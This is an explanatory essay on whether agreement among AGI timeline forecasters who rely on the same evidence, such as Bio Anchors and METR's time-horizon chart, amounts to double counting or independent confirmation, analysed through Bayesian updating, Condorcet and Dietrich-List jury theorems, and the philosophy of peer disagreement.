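# When AGI forecasters agree on shared evidence: double counting or independent confirmation

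## The dispute and the evidence that AGI forecasters share

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually a probability distribution over years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Researchers, company leaders and competitive forecasters publish timelines. Few readers can check the reasoning behind a timeline in detail, so many look instead at whether the forecasters agree.

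Suppose five forecasters publish AGI timelines in the same month, with all five medians between 2031 and 2033. Each forecaster has read the same model of how much computing power AGI would need and the same chart of AI progress. The dispute is over whether a reader then has five reasons to expect AGI around 2032, or one.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that each of them now expected AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027, and that the METR report was the biggest single reason. Mowshowitz (2026) collected other people's revisions in response to the same report in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, along with the views of many sceptics.

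### Two ways to count the agreement

On the double-counting view, five forecasts based on the same model and the same chart give the reader only one reason to believe them. Five competent people who use the same model and chart will reach roughly the same forecast, whether or not the model and chart are any good. If the tasks behind the chart are easier than real work, for example, all five forecasts will be too early, but they will agree as closely as they would if the tasks were representative. The agreement therefore doesn't help the reader tell whether the tasks are representative, and someone who knew only what the five forecasters had read could have predicted it. On this view, the sensible course is to study the model and the chart and ignore how many other people have done so.

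The separate-judgment view starts from the fact that neither item includes a date for AGI. To derive one, a forecaster must decide how far to trust each item, how to extend a trend past its last data point, what level of ability would count, and what the measurements leave out. Each forecaster can make separate mistakes in this weighing, and people do disagree about it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely confirmed METR's November findings, yet he rejected the step from them to superintelligence in 2027, partly because he took them to bear only on the automation of AI research. The five forecasters could therefore have disagreed too. Their five attempts at a hard piece of reasoning instead reached similar results, which would be surprising if the reasoning were mostly error and whim.

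Whether the double-counting view is right depends largely on how much room for judgment the shared evidence leaves. If it leaves little, the view is nearly right. If the evidence is compatible with forecasts decades apart, and the forecasters made their judgments independently, the shared evidence alone doesn't explain their agreement. On either view, agreement about how to interpret the evidence can't correct a fault in the evidence itself. How much room for judgment there is depends on what the shared items contain.

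### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, is now mostly of historical interest, but for some years it was the compute model that nearly everyone in this debate had read. In a lay summary on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, which is not quite the same as AGI.

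The model compares the computing power needed with the computing power available. To estimate the need, Cotra started with the human brain, which she put at about 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second, and multiplied by ten because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. From this she estimated how large a neural network would be, how much data it would need, and so how many operations its training would take. The answer depends heavily on the "effective horizon", roughly how long the system must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Cotra let this range from one second to about thirty years, a factor of a billion. She also considered three other anchors: the information in the genome, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Epoch AI noted in a review of timeline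 models that the estimates across all of these run from 10^24 to 10^52 operations.

On the supply side, Cotra projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast hardware would get cheaper, and how much someone would be willing to spend on one training run. The model uses these projections to calculate, for each year, the probability that the largest affordable run would be large enough. With her settings, the median was 2052.

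Those settings include weights that Cotra chose by judgment rather than measurement. She put 20% on a short effective horizon, 30% on a medium one and 15% on a long one, 10% each on the genome and evolution, 5% on the lifetime anchor, and 10% on the possibility that none of these routes works. She invited readers to put in their own numbers. A forecaster who says that Bio Anchors informs their timeline may therefore have adopted Cotra's date, or may have used only her spreadsheet with different numbers.

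### METR's time horizon

Most forecasters now have a chart from METR in common. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) introduced it to readers of the forum LessWrong with the words "You've all seen it." Cotra, who now works at METR, based her forecast of software abilities in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) on METR's measurements.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, described the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people anything from a second to thirty hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI models then attempted the same tasks. For each model the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

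probability of success = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is how long the task takes a human, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, regardless of how long the AI takes. By release date, the horizons of leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019.

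Task results and human working times yield a time horizon in hours for each model and a growth rate across models. To get from these to a year for AGI, forecasters must make several judgments, including which stretch of the trend to extend and which horizon to wait for. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically but 135 days in 2025. Cotra cites an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From there, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away, and one working year (2,000 hours) is 7.4. The same data therefore gives a date of mid-2027 with the fast doubling time and the one-month target, or spring 2030 with the slow doubling time and the one-year target.

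The larger question is whether any horizon on these tasks amounts to AGI. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

The measurements also involve judgment. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later set of 228 tasks and noted that for 29% of them the human time is an expert's value, because usable timings of people at work did not exist. They also found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on the chart. They did not dispute the exponential growth. The longest estimates are imprecise.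 The 95% confidence interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and that models did worse on work that calls for judgment than on coding.

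### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to turn such measurements into dates with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The December 2025 version starts from METR's trend and a guess about the horizon at which AI could do all of a leading company's coding, which the group calls the Automated Coder milestone. It then adjusts the trend for factors that simple extrapolation would miss. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would bend the trend down, while AI that helps with AI research would bend it up. Later stages cover "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and continue to superintelligence. The user sets the parameters, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from the stated ranges to produce a probability distribution over dates for each milestone.

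Data support only some of the group's parameter values, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses". One guess that matters a great deal is whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about this and that the disagreement can produce vastly different predictions. Partly for that reason, they added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Each author then reaches a forecast by adjusting the results for factors the model omits, such as shortages of training data, and for possible mistakes in the model.

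The shared items also overlap. The AI Futures Model uses METR's trend as an input, and its treatment of training compute follows the line of work that includes Bio Anchors. A forecaster who cites both METR's trend and the model adds some reasoning about compute and automation, but not a second separate measurement of AI progress.

### Bayesian updating and the double count

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it shows exactly where counting something twice goes wrong. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

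new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that AGI arrives by 2032, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then sees a chart of fast progress and judges that progress this fast is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

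A forecaster now says that she has read the chart and that it favours the claim three to one. If the reader, who was already at 43%, multiplies the odds by three again, they rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. Doing the same for the other four forecasters raises the odds to 729 to 4, which is above 99%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about AI since reaching 43%.

The mistake is in the ratio used for the announcement. Once the reader has the chart, the ratio should compare how probable the announcement was given the chart and AGI by 2032 with how probable it was given the chart and no AGI by 2032. If the forecaster would have announced the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The separate-judgment view is consistent with this arithmetic, but it applies to a reader who is unsure whether three was the right factor in the first place. A different announcement might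 have given that reader a reason to change the factor, but this one is a reason to keep it near three, not to multiply by three again.

Multiplying is correct when two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the claim, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't help us predict the other. For example, the readings on two neighbours' outdoor thermometers rise and fall together because both follow the weather. But if we know the true temperature is ten degrees, learning that one thermometer reads half a degree high doesn't help us predict the other's error, so each reading counts in full.

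If the neighbours share one thermometer, its error goes into both of their reports. Anyone who already knows the thermometer's reading learns nothing more about the temperature from either report, so the reading is said to "screen off" the reports from the temperature. If the scale is so faded that the number is hard to make out, a second report helps establish what the thermometer shows, but not whether it is broken. AGI forecasters who share a chart are in something like this last position, though how hard the chart is to interpret remains an open question.

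### From the world to a reported forecast

The route by which a fact about AI ends up in someone's published timeline has five stages:

**world → shared evidence → weighing → conversation with others → reported forecast**

Errors can enter at every step. The measurements used as evidence may not be representative of the world. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies, and finds the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google at an 80% success rate. If Naam is right, everyone who relies on the chart shares the error. Forecasters can also make errors when they weigh the evidence, by choosing the wrong doubling times, anchors or thresholds, and those errors can differ from person to person.

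Forecasts can become less independent when forecasters talk to each other. In the August 2026 update to the AI Futures Model, Daniel Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for AI's speed-up of programmers than he otherwise would have, partly out of deference to two researchers he respects. Deferring to them may well have improved his estimate, but it also made his estimate partly dependent on theirs.

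The chain leaves out private evidence. An employee of an AI company may have used models that the public has not seen, in which case her forecast also draws on evidence outside the shared items. Agreement between her and an outsider can therefore provide new information about AI. The five forecasters who have only the model and the chart have no evidence beyond what they share, so a reader who knew exactly what that evidence supports would learn nothing from them about the date. The separate-judgment view depends on few readers knowing this.

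## What agreement can add when everyone reads the same evidence

Suppose a reader can't judge for herself what the compute models and the time-horizon chart support. How much should she learn from the agreement of five forecasters who have studied both? The same question arises with juries, whose members hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, then each decide what the evidence shows. The mathematical theory of juries offers a way to calculate the answer.

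### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first jury theorem in 1785. In the theorem, a jury votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every juror has the same probability p of voting correctly, and that p is above one half. In the usual modern statement of the theorem, the votes are also independent given the truth, like the readings of two separate thermometers.

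Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the right answer, and with more tosses it becomes more likely that most land on that side. If p is 0.7, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time.

If this applied to AGI timelines, we could settle whether AGI will arrive by 2032 by polling enough people who do slightly better than chance. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why it usually doesn't apply. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and every juror concludes that the person was there, adding jurors won't help, because they will see the same hair.

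They also showed that jurors who see the same evidence violate Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent given the truth. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty, and you learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". You would infer that the evidence in court was badly misleading, and you would expect the eleventh juror to vote "not guilty" as well. If the votes were independent given the truth, you would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten. Condorcet's assumption suits a situation in which each juror has a separate item of evidence.

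### Votes that depend on shared evidence

Dietrich and List therefore put the evidence between the truth and the votes:

**truth → shared evidence → each juror's vote**

Jurors in this model differ only in how they interpret what they have all seen. One takes the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another takes it as a sign of guilt. The model has three assumptions:

- Common signal: once we hold the evidence fixed, the truth makes no further difference to how the jurors are likely to vote. In the language of the shared thermometer, the evidence screens off the votes from the truth.
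- Independence given the evidence: once we hold the evidence fixed, one juror's vote tells us nothing about another's.
- Competence given the evidence: every possible body of evidence has an ideal reading, the verdict that the best possible interpreter would reach without knowing the truth. Each juror matches the ideal reading with a probability above one half. This probability can depend on the evidence. It might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing.

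Evidence is misleading when its ideal reading is false, as in the case of the hair. Dietrich and List make the ideal reading precise by describing an interpreter who knows how probable the evidence would be under guilt and under innocence. This interpreter starts from a prior probability of guilt, updates it by Bayes's rule, and votes "guilty" if the result passes a threshold. For the claim "AGI by 2032", the natural threshold is 50%. The prior can be objective or shared by the whole group. This is a restriction, because two AGI forecasters with very different priors about fast technological change could disagree without either misreading the evidence.

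The main result, Theorem 4, is that as the number of jurors grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading approaches 1, while the probability that it matches the truth approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The proof starts by holding the evidence fixed. The votes are then independent, and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading. By the law of large numbers, the share of jurors who match it converges to a value above one half as the jury grows. The same holds for every other body of evidence the jury could have seen, which proves the first part. The second part follows because a majority that matches the ideal reading is right exactly when that reading is right.

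So adding jurors can remove errors of interpretation, because those errors differ from juror to juror and the majority outvotes them. An error in the evidence affects every juror, so adding more doesn't help. If the evidence has an 80% chance of not being misleading and each juror has a 70% chance of matching the ideal reading, the majority in a jury of five is right 70% of the time, rather than the 84% given by Condorcet's theorem. With eleven jurors the majority is right 75% of the time, and no jury does better than 80%.

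### Five forecasters on AGI by 2032

A reader of forecasts faces the question the other way round. She knows the votes and wants the probability of the claim. Write r for her prior probability, a for the probability that the evidence is not misleading if the claim is true, and b for the probability that it is not misleading if the claim is false. After n forecasters have all answered "yes", the result that Dietrich and List give as Corollary 2 comes to this in terms of odds:

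new odds = r/(1 − r) × (aL + 1 − a) / ((1 − b)L + b), where L = (p/(1 − p))^n

L measures how strongly the votes favour "yes" as the ideal reading. It grows without limit as more forecasters join in, but the fraction containing it never exceeds a/(1 − b).

A reader might start with a 50% prior on "AGI by 2032". Assume the evidence has a 0.8 probability of being non-misleading, whether or not the claim is true, and each forecaster has a 0.7 probability of matching the ideal reading. These numbers are only illustrative. If AGI does arrive by 2032, a forecaster can say "yes" by reading non-misleading evidence correctly (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), for a total probability of 0.62. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the probability of a "yes" is 0.38. One "yes" therefore moves the reader from 50% to 62%.

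With an even prior and symmetric evidence, the calculation is easier if we first find q, the probability that the ideal reading is "yes". The probability of AGI by 2032 is then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). After one "yes", q is 0.7. After five, the odds are (0.7/0.3)^5, about 69 to 1, so q is nearly 0.99 and the probability of AGI is 79%. After ten, q is above 0.999 and the probability is 80%. An eleventh "yes" can only move q closer to 1, where the probability is still 80%.

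Someone who double counts would instead treat the forecasters' answers as independent given the truth. Since each answer is right 62% of the time, she would multiply her odds by 62/38 for every "yes", reaching 92% after five forecasters and 99% after ten. The table shows both calculations, including for forecasters who find the evidence harder or easier to read.

| Forecasters, all answering "yes" | Match ideal reading 55% of the time | Match it 70% of the time | Match it 95% of the time | Double count, each right 62% of the time |
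|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 62% | 77% | 62% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 64% | 79% | 80% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 20 | 79% | 80% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The 80% ceiling depends on the prior. Agreement among any number of forecasters can multiply the odds by at most 0.8/0.2, or four, so a sceptical reader who starts at 20% can reach at most 50%. If she will change her plans only when the probability passes 90%, polling more forecasters can't raise it that far. Dietrich and List make the same point about reasonable doubt. If the evidence can't support a high enough probability of guilt, a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors won't justify a conviction.

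False alarms limit the factor most. Suppose AI progress in 2026 would often look fast even if AGI were decades away, so that the ideal reading is "yes" in half of the worlds where AGI is decades away and in 90% of the worlds where it arrives by 2032. The factor is then at most 0.9/0.5, and agreement on "yes" can raise an even prior to at most 64%. Agreement on "no" would be more informative in this case, and could lower the same prior to as little as 17%.

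A few dissenters don't matter much. When all forecasters are equally competent, the formula uses only the margin between "yes" and "no", so four against one gives 76%, the same as three against none. In a very large group, a 70% majority gives 80%, the same as unanimity.

Perfect agreement should make the reader a little suspicious of her assumptions. If forecasters work separately and each matches the ideal reading 70% of the time, five of them will be unanimous in only 17% of cases, and ten in 3%. If all ten agree, probably either the evidence was easier to read than she assumed, or the forecasters did not reach their answers separately.

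### Easy evidence and hard evidence

If forecasters match the ideal reading of the evidence 95% of the time, the first forecast brings the reader's confidence to 77% and all the others together add three points. If they match it only 70% of the time, the four forecasts after the first add 17 points. The double-counting view is right that shared evidence limits how confident the reader can become, and that more forecasters reading the same chart can't raise that limit. But it goes too far if it holds that five forecasts are worth no more than one, which is true only when a single forecaster can be trusted to read the evidence correctly.

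Agreement can add the most when the evidence is hard to read, but more forecasters have to agree. If each one matches the ideal reading 55% of the time, agreement can eventually raise the reader's confidence from 53% to 80%, a larger gain than in the other cases. Five who agree raise it only to 64%, and it takes about twenty to come near 80%. But a panel of that size will almost never be unanimous on evidence this confusing.

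A reader who already knows the ideal reading still learns nothing from agreement. If that reading is "no", her probability is 20%, and it should stay there when five forecasters answer "yes". More realistically, a reader who has studied the chart has only her own fallible reading of it. If she reads it as "no", is as reliable as the others, and all five of them say "yes", the margin is four and the formula gives a probability of 78%. Philosophers dispute whether she should count her own reading as one vote among six.

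After five agreeing forecasters at 70%, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the evidence, so more work on the evidence would help more than a sixth forecaster, who can add less than one point. If a check on the chart raised the probability that it isn't misleading from 0.8 to 0.9, the reader would go from 79% to 89%. A second, separately produced body of evidence that is as good as the first and has the same ideal reading could take her to 94%.

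That last figure assumes that the second body of evidence is independent of the first given the truth, which is a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of several doctors who each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient. Each doctor adds new information, not just another interpretation of existing information. But something about the patient's physiology might make all the tests unreliable at once. Similarly, a second group of researchers could write a completely new set of tasks for AI models, but if both groups used only tasks that a program can score, both charts could still overstate how close AI is to doing ordinary jobs.

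### When readers share a mistaken method

The competence assumption is the easiest one to doubt. It requires each forecaster to do better than chance on every possible body of evidence, including the one in front of them. Suppose that most AGI forecasters learned how to extend a trend from the same few writers, and that this method fails on this particular chart. Each forecaster might then match the ideal reading only 30% of the time. A majority of eleven such forecasters would match it 8% of the time, and a larger group would do worse.

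The reader can't see whether this has happened. Say she gives it a 20% chance, and otherwise keeps the 70% figure. One "yes" now takes her to 57%, five take her to 67%, and no number takes her above 68%. The ceiling is lower because she can't tell unanimous forecasters with a sound method from unanimous forecasters with a bad one. The 68% is the chance that method and evidence are both fine (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) plus the chance that both are wrong and the errors cancel (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

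In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) call anything that influences two or more people's opinions a common cause. Shared evidence is only one kind. Sunny weather is another, since it might put all the jurors in a generous mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds shared language, concepts, methods and hypotheses. In a talk on the same work, *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011) considered the economists who advised governments in 2007, before the banking crisis. These economists had the same apparently safe bank balance sheets and the same theoretical assumptions about how an economy works, and both pushed them towards the same mistake.

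This changes what we must hold fixed before we can treat opinions as independent. Condorcet held only the truth fixed, and Dietrich and List held the evidence fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved that if no opinion causes another, opinions are independent once we hold all their common causes fixed. For AGI forecasters, these causes include the METR chart, the compute models, and the habits of thought they picked up from the same blogs and colleagues. For example, if two forecasters both assume that trends in computing continue until something breaks them, that assumption is a common cause even though it doesn't appear on any chart.

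But a longer list of fixed circumstances makes the competence assumption harder to believe. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* gives the example of an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security camera. Jurors may well be right in most court cases, but they will mostly be wrong in cases like this one. The more circumstances we hold fixed, the more of these unlucky cases we single out, so independence and competence are rarely plausible together.

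Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by giving up the assumption that people always do better than chance. In their simplest version, some problems are easy, and each person is right about them with probability p. Others are hard, meaning that the circumstances mislead people, and each person is right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the problem is easy. It rises towards this limit if easy problems are more common than hard ones. If hard problems are more common, it falls, so one person is more likely to be right than the majority of a hundred.

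This depends on easy problems being as easy as hard ones are hard. Dietrich and Spiekermann gave an example where that condition fails. Economists are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on equally common difficult ones, so a single economist is right 74% of the time. A very large panel is almost always right about the easy problems and almost always wrong about the difficult ones, so it is right only half the time. The decline is slow because 49% is so close to an even chance, and a panel of 1,001 would still be right about 63% of the time. Among the dozen or so people whose AGI timelines a typical reader follows, such a slight tendency toward the wrong answer hardly matters, though a shared method that is wrong 70% of the time matters a great deal.

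Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to think that easy problems are more common. A person who noticed that she was wrong more often than right on yes-or-no questions could reverse her answers, so systematic error of this kind shouldn't last. The argument is reasonable for weather forecasters, who find out the next day how they did. It is weaker for AGI timelines, because AGI arrives at most once and a forecaster can't build up a record on the question. She can build one up on shorter-range predictions, such as next year's time horizons, but she could be very good at those and still be wrong about which time horizon would amount to AGI.

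In this framework, agreement counts for more when forecasters use different methods. The reader who feared a shared mistaken method had a ceiling of 68%. Suppose she finds two large groups of forecasters, one that extends trends and one that reasons quite differently, each with an independent 20% chance of being misled by its method. If both groups agree on "yes", her probability rises to 76%. It still can't exceed 80%, because both groups rely on the same evidence.

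### How a forecast differs from a verdict

Dietrich and List's jury model can still apply to AGI forecasts even though the evidence comes before the event. In the basic model the truth causes the evidence, as when a crime leaves traces that are later shown at trial, but AGI in 2032 can't have caused a chart that METR drew in 2026. Dietrich and List considered a similar case, in which a defendant bought a gun two days before the murder. The purchase is evidence of guilt, but the murder didn't cause it. They showed that their theorems still hold if the evidence causes the truth, or if the two have a common cause, provided that the truth is connected to the votes only through the evidence. Investment, chips and research ideas are common causes of this kind, since they influence both today's measurements and the date of AGI.

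A more serious problem is that forecasts might change the outcome. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude cases in which opinions help determine the fact they are about, such as a bank run that happens because people predicted it. A consensus on short AGI timelines could bring AGI sooner by drawing more money into AI, or delay it by alarming governments into restricting AI. One forecaster's blog post probably does neither, but agreement among many prominent forecasters is more likely to, and the jury models give no clear guidance in that case.

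Conversation between forecasters is easier to account for, because it can be treated as part of the shared evidence. Dietrich and List (2002), in a draft of their paper, treated everything jurors say to each other before the vote this way. A debate that all the forecasters followed is then one more piece of evidence they share, and it can be misleading like any other. But the approach fails if one forecaster publishes a date and the next moves towards it, because the first forecast has then influenced the second, and the two are no longer independent even given the shared evidence. Jurors can avoid this by voting in secret, but most AGI forecasters publish under their own names at different times.

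### From yes or no to a range of years

The models above treat an AGI timeline as a yes-or-no vote. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2032 a probability of 51% and one who gives it 95% both count as "yes". Two forecasters with a median of 2031 also both count as "yes", even if one thinks AGI is nearly certain by 2036 and the other gives it a one-in-three chance of coming after 2060. Those two would disagree about almost any plan for the 2040s.

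It also becomes less clear what counts as misleading evidence. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2032, a "yes" vote is false, but a forecast of 60% isn't, since it left a 40% chance of that outcome. The ideal reading of the evidence would be a whole distribution, and we would need to measure how far a forecast is from that distribution and how far the distribution is from the truth. The competence assumption has no obvious translation either, because "better than one half" only makes sense with two answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann designed their account of independence to cover degrees of belief as well as votes, but left a jury theorem for degrees of belief to future work.

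One of the results for cases in between concerns averages of numerical estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if estimates are independent given the truth, have the same distribution and are correct on average, their mean approaches the true value as the group grows. The encyclopedia calls the last condition suspicious, and shared evidence is a good reason to doubt it. If the ideal reading of today's charts gives a median of 2032 but AGI arrives in 2040, competent forecasters' medians will scatter around 2032, and averaging more of them will bring the reader closer to 2032 rather than 2040.

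Another result, by Christian List and Robert Goodin, covers a choice among several options. Each person no longer has to be right more than half the time, only more likely to vote for the correct option than for any single wrong one. This suggests that the yes-or-no model understates how much agreement can tell us about the reading of the evidence. Suppose the coming decades are divided into ten periods, each equally likely beforehand to be the one that an ideal reading of the evidence would pick. Each forecaster picks that period 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The chance of having picked the ideal period is then 30% for one forecaster, 86% if three forecasters choose the same period, and 99% if five do. Forecasters who are usually wrong can still be very informative when they agree, because their wrong answers are spread over nine periods.

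However, the calculation assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over ten periods, and they may not be. Forecasters who go wrong may drift towards a round number like 2030, or towards a date familiar from a well-known model, as Cotra's median of 2052 once was. If a confused forecaster is as likely to choose the familiar date as a careful one is to choose the ideal date, then agreement on the familiar date is weak evidence of who was careful.

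Agreement is also less informative when a claim is very precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a climate panel may be good at recognising that temperatures will rise but bad at recognising that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, even when that is true. The same problem arises when forecasters are asked whether AGI will arrive in 2032, rather than by 2032. Sensible forecasters will say "no" to 2032 and to every other single year, because no single year has a probability above one half. If AGI does arrive, they will all have been wrong about the year it arrives, and the reader will have learned from their agreement only that exact dates are hard to predict.

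## Whether another person's reading of the same evidence is itself evidence

The jury formulas suit a reader who can't interpret the evidence herself. Many readers of AGI forecasts have studied METR's chart and formed their own view, and philosophers disagree about what such a reader should make of someone else's view. Most of their examples involve disagreement, but their conclusions have consequences for agreement too. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2032 a probability of 70%, and thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague who has studied the same evidence will agree with her. If disagreement would lower her probability to 50%, agreement must raise it to 75%, because her present 70% has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. If disagreement shouldn't change her probability, agreement shouldn't either.

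### Reasoners who never make mistakes

Two ideal reasoners who start with the same probability and see the same evidence would learn nothing from agreeing, because each could work out the other's answer in advance. If both start at 20% for AGI by 2032 and see the three-to-one chart from the earlier example, both reach 43% by Bayes's rule.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people update by Bayes's rule from the same prior, and their opinions are common knowledge between them, they can't go on disagreeing. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, pointed out that the theorem is about people with different evidence. Each can learn from the other's opinion because it reflects evidence she hasn't seen. Once they have the same evidence, the shared prior alone guarantees that they agree, so the theorem doesn't cover two people who have read the same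 chart and still differ.

Human forecasters can disagree about the same evidence because they start from different priors or because one of them makes a mistake, such as overlooking a data point, miscalculating, or giving too much weight to whatever she read last. If a second opinion on the same evidence is worth anything, it is mainly because forecasters make mistakes like these.

### Kelly's double-counting argument

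Kelly's paper is about epistemic peers, people who know the evidence and arguments on a question equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. He argued that a person who has thoroughly examined the evidence can reasonably keep her view when a peer rejects it.

Kelly accepted that a peer's opinion is evidence of a kind. If a sensible colleague concludes from the chart that AGI will arrive by 2032, that is some reason to think the chart supports this conclusion. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is roughly evidence about what other evidence supports or about how well someone has reasoned from it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* warns that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find. But Kelly doubted that the colleague's opinion is also evidence about when AGI will arrive for a reader who already has the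 chart.

His reason was that the colleague herself doesn't treat her belief as evidence. If we ask her why she expects AGI by 2032, she will talk about doubling times and thresholds, not the fact that she believes it. If she later decided that the chart was too weak to support her view, she wouldn't cite her belief as a reason to keep that view. A reader who lists both the chart and her belief is therefore counting a reason that she doesn't, even though her belief rests entirely on the chart. Kelly suggested that this amounts to counting the chart twice.

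He compared the reader to an insurance company. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers tend to drive recklessly. If a company knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, her age would no longer matter, and charging extra for it would count the same risk twice. Similarly, courts may admit a transcription of a document when the original is lost, but not when they have the original.

The insurance comparison is flawed. A company that knows how a teenager drives has the fact that her age stood in for. A colleague's opinion stands in for what the chart supports, and a reader who has the chart has only her own attempt to work that out. She is like someone with an original document in difficult handwriting, who would do well to look at another person's transcription. Nor does it settle the matter that the colleague leaves her own belief off her list of evidence. The colleague does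 so because she can't use her own reasoning to check itself, but she could use the reader's reasoning as a check. Kelly didn't consider the argument decisive, and called the way the two kinds of evidence interact extremely complicated.

Kelly had another argument that applies directly to agreement. Experts are split between two answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Kelly imagined a world with exactly the same arguments, in which everyone who had studied the problem favoured the same answer for no deep reason. A student in that world could reflect that equally capable people might easily have gone the other way, as they have in ours, so the unanimity shouldn't sway her. That seems right, but only because Kelly stipulated that the unanimity was a fluke. A student who didn't know this would reasonably suspect that the favoured answer had the better arguments, since good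 arguments are a common reason for capable people to agree.

### A peer's opinion as a check on one's own reasoning

On the conciliatory view, a peer's disagreement should usually make us much less confident. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a strict version, the equal weight view, which gives a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. Under this view, a person should estimate, before thinking a question through, how likely she is to be the one who is right if she and her peer disagree. If they then disagree, she should keep that estimate, which is 50% for equally reliable people.

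Elga supported this by considering the alternative. Suppose that whenever a forecaster disagrees with her peer, she is entitled to be 70% confident that the peer is mistaken. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy and would conclude that she was the better judge. But she would only have compared her answers with her peer's, which can't show who is better.

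Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, treated disagreement, like learning that one is tired or has taken a drug, as evidence that one's thinking may have gone wrong. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, retold two of Christensen's examples. In one, a doctor prescribes a treatment, then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours, and becomes less confident until he can recheck his reasoning. In the other, two friends who have been equally accurate in the past split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. One gets $42 and the other $45, and the one who got $42 should think the two answers about equally likely.

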